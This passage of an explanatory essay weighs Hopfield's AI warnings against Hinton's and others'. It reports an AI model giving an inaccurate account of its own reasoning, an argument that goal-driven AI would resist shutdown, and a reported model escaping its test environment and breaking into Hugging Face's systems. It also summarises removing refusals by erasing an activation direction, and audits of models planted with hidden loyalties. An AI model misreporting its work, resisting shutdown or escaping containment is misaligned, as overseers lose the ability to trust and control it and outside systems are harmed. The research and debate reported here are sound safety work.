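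In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that models did no better than guessing on some tests until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even under smoother scoring. Anthropic still lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its risk report.

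Hopfield's argument applies even if unforeseen properties emerge gradually. Gradual change gives warning only if somebody thought to measure the right property beforehand. Nobody was tracking how hostile a model becomes after training on insecure code, because nobody had a reason to expect hostility.

### Understanding without control

People can also understand a technology very well and still have little control over how others use it. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the danger of the hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior". Hopfield made a similar point about nuclear weapons to the Swarthmore student newspaper.

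Understanding a model can even make it easier to misuse, because knowing how a safeguard works can show people how to remove it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, whose weights anyone can download. They found a single pattern of internal activity in each model that made it refuse harmful requests, and they could turn off the refusals by erasing that pattern.

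This objection doesn't refute Hopfield's claim, because he called understanding essential, not sufficient. It does, however, show a limit to his remedy. Better science would help prevent machines from doing things their makers never intended, but it would do little about the other fear he raised at Princeton, that some people will use technology to control the rest.

### What can researchers see inside a model?

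Interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, has made real progress since Hopfield spoke. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one pathway that estimates the approximate sum and another that computes its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A model's account of its own reasoning may therefore be wrong, and checking it requires examining its internal computations. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

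Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used related methods on the insecure-code effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They split the model's internal activity into many patterns and compared these before and after the harmful training. One pattern, normally active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters, had the strongest influence. Strengthening it in the original model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This is more or less what Hopfield asked for, a short and true explanation of a strange behaviour that also suggests a remedy. But the researchers already knew that something was wrong and roughly where to look.

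Finding a problem that nobody has reported is harder. In *AuditBench* (2026), Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that it did not reveal when asked. An AI agent tried to discover the behaviours with various tools. Tools for reading a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied questions and analysed its replies. Some tools that had worked well on their own did not help the agent. The researchers had also planted these behaviours deliberately, whereas Hopfield was worried about behaviours that nobody has thought of.

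### How much can a developer rule out?

Anthropic argues in its risk report that serious misalignment is very unlikely to run through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. Misalignment here means pursuing aims the model's makers did not intend. The company draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

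Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

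This is close to Hopfield's complaint, but it comes two years later and with far more evidence to examine. It also means the reassurance weakens as the models improve. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much greater access to the company's data, considered the danger that AI speeds up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

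## How were the warnings received, and where do they stand in the debate about AI risk?

Most of the people who responded to the new laureates' warnings in October 2024 were responding to Hinton. AFP gave Hopfield a story of his own, but Hinton was already famous for leaving Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In Fortune, Meyer's *AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield win Nobel Prize for physics* (2024) called Hinton "by far the better-known of the two" and described his fears. The story appeared on the morning of the prize, hours before Hopfield spoke at Princeton, so it could not have covered his warnings. But when Fortune updated it two days later, it added a quotation only from Hinton. On the same day, Fortune published a profile, Confino's *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (2024), which mentions Hopfield only as the co-winner.

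### Was it a prize for physics?

Many physicists spent that week arguing about whether the work was physics. Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* quotes both sides. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery". Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist in Munich, said the research belonged to computer science and that physics had lost its yearly chance to be noticed. Matt Strassler, a theorist at Harvard, thought it belonged to several fields, including physics. Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize, wanted the award to expand into new areas.

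Hopfield had a better claim to a physics prize than Hinton. Hinton told Fortune he was surprised to win "because I am not a physicist". Hopfield told AP that his network borrows from the physics of solids, and that people who aren't motivated by physics "just don't tackle the class of problems" he worked on. In *Who won the Nobel Prizes of 2024*, the science writer Philip Ball (2024) rejected the complaint that the work wasn't physics in Hopfield's case, because his thinking is grounded in theoretical physics, but called Hinton "another matter".

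This quarrel affects the warning because Hopfield said he was unnerved "as a physicist". Another science writer, Anil Ananthaswamy, told Scientific American that both laureates' networks are based on the physical idea of energy, but that the connection weakened with later feedforward methods. A critic could therefore say that physics gives Hopfield no special insight into today's models. But Lenka Zdeborová, who studies the statistical physics of computation in Lausanne, said that researchers need the physicist's "way of thinking" to study machine learning. She was commenting on the prize, not the warning, but she came closer to Hopfield's call for understanding than the other scientists quoted in the article.

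### Who answered Hopfield?

Ellen Moons, who chairs the Nobel Committee for Physics, mentioned the risks when the prize was announced. According to Newsday, she said that AI's rapid development had raised concerns and that everybody shares a duty to use it safely and ethically. She was talking about how people use AI and did not address Hopfield's complaint that nobody understands it. The prize was not a reward for the warnings. When AP asked Yoshua Bengio whether Hinton's warnings might have influenced the committee, he dismissed the idea, saying the award was for "very early work when we thought that everything would be rosy".

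The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, did address Hopfield by name. In *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners*, its executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024), congratulates both laureates, credits them with "sounding the alarm" and cites Hopfield's signature on the letter. The institute had an obvious interest in claiming them as allies, and the statement moves directly from their names to the institute's demand for accountability and oversight. Hopfield had signed a letter with such demands, but he didn't repeat them at Princeton.

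Two of Hinton's colleagues commented on the risks in the AP story, but only in reply to Hinton. Nick Frosst, his first hire at Google's AI division in Toronto and later a founder of the AI company Cohere, denied that neural networks and language models "as they exist today" pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. He said that he and Hinton disagree mostly about the timescale and about which technology to fear. Hopfield could have accepted all of this, since he was talking about abilities that AI had yet to develop. Bengio shared Hinton's worry about losing control and also asked whether machines smarter than people will act morally. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said, and people should find out before they build such machines. His argument is close to Hopfield's, but stricter than what Hopfield reportedly said at Princeton,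 where he didn't ask anybody to stop building. Hopfield had, however, asked for a pause in a letter he signed in 2023.

In December the Nobel committees gave the Peace Prize to Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group working to end nuclear war. *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, a Scientific American essay by the mathematician Y Cooper, connects that award to the prizes for AI work the same year. The committees had once rewarded physicists and chemists for uncovering the structure of the atom, and decades later they were rewarding people who dealt with the consequences. Cooper fears that AI will take the same course and wants scientists to follow the example of Joseph Rotblat, the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort stopped, or Lise Meitner, who refused to join it. Hopfield, who also avoided weapons work, would have been a good example, but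 Cooper never mentions him. The essay also describes Demis Hassabis, who won for chemistry, as a physics laureate.

One sceptic, Krietzberg, did name both men in *The Nobel Prize and the mainstreaming of AI’s X-Risk*, published in the newsletter The Deep View the day after the award. He argues that fearing an AI takeover means assuming that computers can reproduce human-like thought, that such thought brings sentience, and that a sentient machine would act on a will of its own. He says scientists know too little about thought and consciousness to assume any of this. He also worries that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as fraud, biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers.

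Krietzberg's criticism is aimed at Hinton, and most of it doesn't apply to Hopfield, whose argument requires only a hidden fault in a system that runs something important, not a sentient machine. Krietzberg grants this danger, writing that existing models could cause catastrophic damage if people let them operate in risky settings without supervision. He also makes the same point Hopfield made in 2020, that models work well only on inputs that resemble their training data. Hopfield took this as a reason to be unsure what a network will do, while Krietzberg took it as a reason to doubt that AI would become very powerful, a doubt that has held up poorly.

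### How do the two laureates differ?

On the day of the prize, Hinton told reporters in Toronto that less intelligent things very rarely control more intelligent ones, according to CGTN. He therefore wonders whether AI will take control once it is smarter than people. Confino gives one reason why Hinton expects AI to become smarter. When one copy of a model learns something, all the other copies can have it at once, whereas teaching another person quantum mechanics is slow and painful.

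On its own, the argument about control is fairly weak. Its familiar examples are people and animals, which evolved to look after themselves, whereas an AI system has whatever aims its training gives it. Hinton's second argument partly addresses this weakness. A system with a goal will tend to adopt subgoals that help it reach that goal, and it can hardly achieve anything once switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off whatever its goal is. In September 2026, the month he briefed US senators, Hinton said that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even without a malicious person behind it (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

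Hopfield argues from missing understanding and Hinton from a comparison of AI's intelligence with people's, so one argument can apply where the other doesn't. If researchers came to understand a superintelligent system completely, that would answer Hopfield, but Hinton could still ask how anybody would control it. If a poorly understood system no cleverer than a person ran an electricity grid, only Hopfield's argument would apply. In practice their worries overlap. Confino traces much of Hinton's concern to how little people know about AI, and Hopfield asked whether people could live alongside something faster and bigger than they are.

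Hopfield and Hinton also differ in what they want done. Hopfield asked for a better understanding of AI and left it to others to decide how to get it. On the day of the prize, Hinton said that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety and that governments should force the large companies to supply the computing power. He has since signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes a letter he later signed with more than 100 other experts, calling for independent oversight of the leading AI companies.

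Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) also reports that Hinton feels a kind of regret about his work. He would do the work again in the same circumstances but fears it may not turn out well. Hopfield expressed no regret in the remarks AFP and AP quoted. He told AP he was still amazed by the impact of his 1982 paper.

### Hinton's figures

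Hinton's estimates have grown more definite, though not steadily. Asked in March 2023 whether AI could wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable," according to the Philippine news outlet Inquirer. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance of extinction within 30 years was 10% to 20%. In August 2026 he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

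Hinton made the fullest statement on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026. The presenter asked him about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had put the chance that AI kills everybody within ten years at more than 10%. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), Hinton answered that 10% seemed reasonable but that nobody really knows how to produce such a figure, and that it would be silly to say 1%. If nobody knows how to make the estimate, it is hard to see how Hinton can rule out 1%.

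He was clearer about timing. He used to think such a disaster was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, but over ten years it is about 1% a year, so the annual risk can grow even though the overall figure has hardly moved.

Reports also differ on which event Hinton is estimating. Scribner describes the 10% to 20% as the chance that AI causes "societal collapse", which most people could survive. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Hinton's most recent statement gives no number. When Channel 4 News asked him in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that", as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’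 is coming*.

### Where would Hopfield fall on such a scale?

Yann LeCun is near the other end of the debate. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, and Krietzberg quotes him calling the idea of existential risk "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun has long held that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines, since being intelligent is not the same as wanting to dominate. This addresses Hinton's first argument directly, and his argument about subgoals less directly. It doesn't address Hopfield's concern, because a hidden fault can do damage even in a machine that has no desires.

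Most researchers have been somewhere in between. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second possibility is included in the first, so it can't be more likely, which suggests that the answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded. They are also three years old, and the models have changed greatly since.

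Hopfield's remarks can't be converted to a probability on this scale because he specified neither a definite event nor a period of time. "Very unnerving" could describe a 1% chance of disaster as well as a 30% chance, since people find both unnerving when the stakes are high enough.

Somebody who rolls a fair die can say that the chance of a six is one in six because they know how the die behaves. Somebody facing an unfamiliar machine with six buttons, one of which may set off an alarm, might also say one in six, but only because they don't know how the machine behaves and have no better figure. Hopfield was complaining that we are in the second position with AI. Hinton concedes this point when he calls his own figure for the risk from AI a guess.

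### How much is a laureate's opinion worth?

Ball worried that the Nobel would seem to validate Hinton's "errant comments" on AI, because the prizes are known for giving scientists "undeserved guru status". The newsletter Disconnect, in a piece first published by the Toronto Star, argues that Hinton's skill at advancing AI models doesn't qualify him to judge how they will affect society. It suggests he has fallen for the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding it didn't have. Neither piece discusses Hopfield's warning, and Ball plainly admires him, but the general objection applies to him too.

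Hopfield's experience supports some parts of his warning better than others. He spent his career studying systems whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts. He was president of the American Physical Society in 2006 and received the Boltzmann Medal for statistical physics in 2022. When he says that large systems can have properties nobody expected, he speaks as an expert. But he did not build modern language models, and his opinion on how likely they are to do something terrible deserves no more weight than that of other well-informed scientists.

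Hopfield's years in biology may also be relevant. In a 2014 article quoted by Physics World, he wrote that mathematical theory had "great predictive power in physics, but very little in biology". If a trained model turns out to be more like an organism than a magnet, the understanding he wants may never look like the neat theory of his own network, and his experience in biology put him in a better position than most physicists to know this.

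The people who build the models know far more about them, but many also earn their living from them. Frosst co-founded an AI company, and Jensen Huang, who has attacked Hinton's warnings more fiercely than most, runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. A financial interest doesn't make anyone wrong. Counting prizes doesn't settle the matter either, since the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree with each other.

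### The argument in late 2026

On Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026, Huang said that Hinton's 10% figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist "doesn't make it scientific", as Scribner reports. He also said that such talk could frighten young people out of going to college, and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October. According to Constantin, he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that rogue AI agents communicating with one another had sounded like science fiction only a few years earlier, "and it's all happened".

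Huang is right that no research produces the 10% figure, but no research produces a reassuring figure either. His claim about Hinton's record goes too far, though Hinton has made at least one famous mistake. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, but hospitals kept hiring them. The bus comparison is also flawed, since a bus company could calculate the 10% from records of past crashes. It does show that people can make a sensible decision without an exact number, because few would board at 2% either. Hopfield would object that nobody knows how the brakes work, which is a reason to inspect the bus whatever the odds of a crash.

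On the day the interview appeared, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries published an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) describes their proposals. An international body would set standards for containing such models and keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. Developers would at first keep advanced models isolated from outside networks and under independent oversight. The signers consider voluntary promises inadequate. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord that contains such promises but has no formal means of enforcement.

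The letter responds to incidents that summer, when an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026) quotes David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, as saying that the signers were concerned about models "breaking containment during testing". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had also recently suggested an international board to regulate the testing and release of models, but the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems.

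The letter is much more concrete than anything Hopfield proposed, and it asks for something different. People can contain a model without understanding it, as biologists in the 1970s did with their bacteria. But the people who design the containment have to guess what the model can do, and Hopfield said nobody knows that.

LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. The reports partly support this, since some of the models got out of test environments that people had not secured properly. Better engineering would have prevented those escapes, but it would help less against a model with an ability that its developers had not thought to test for.
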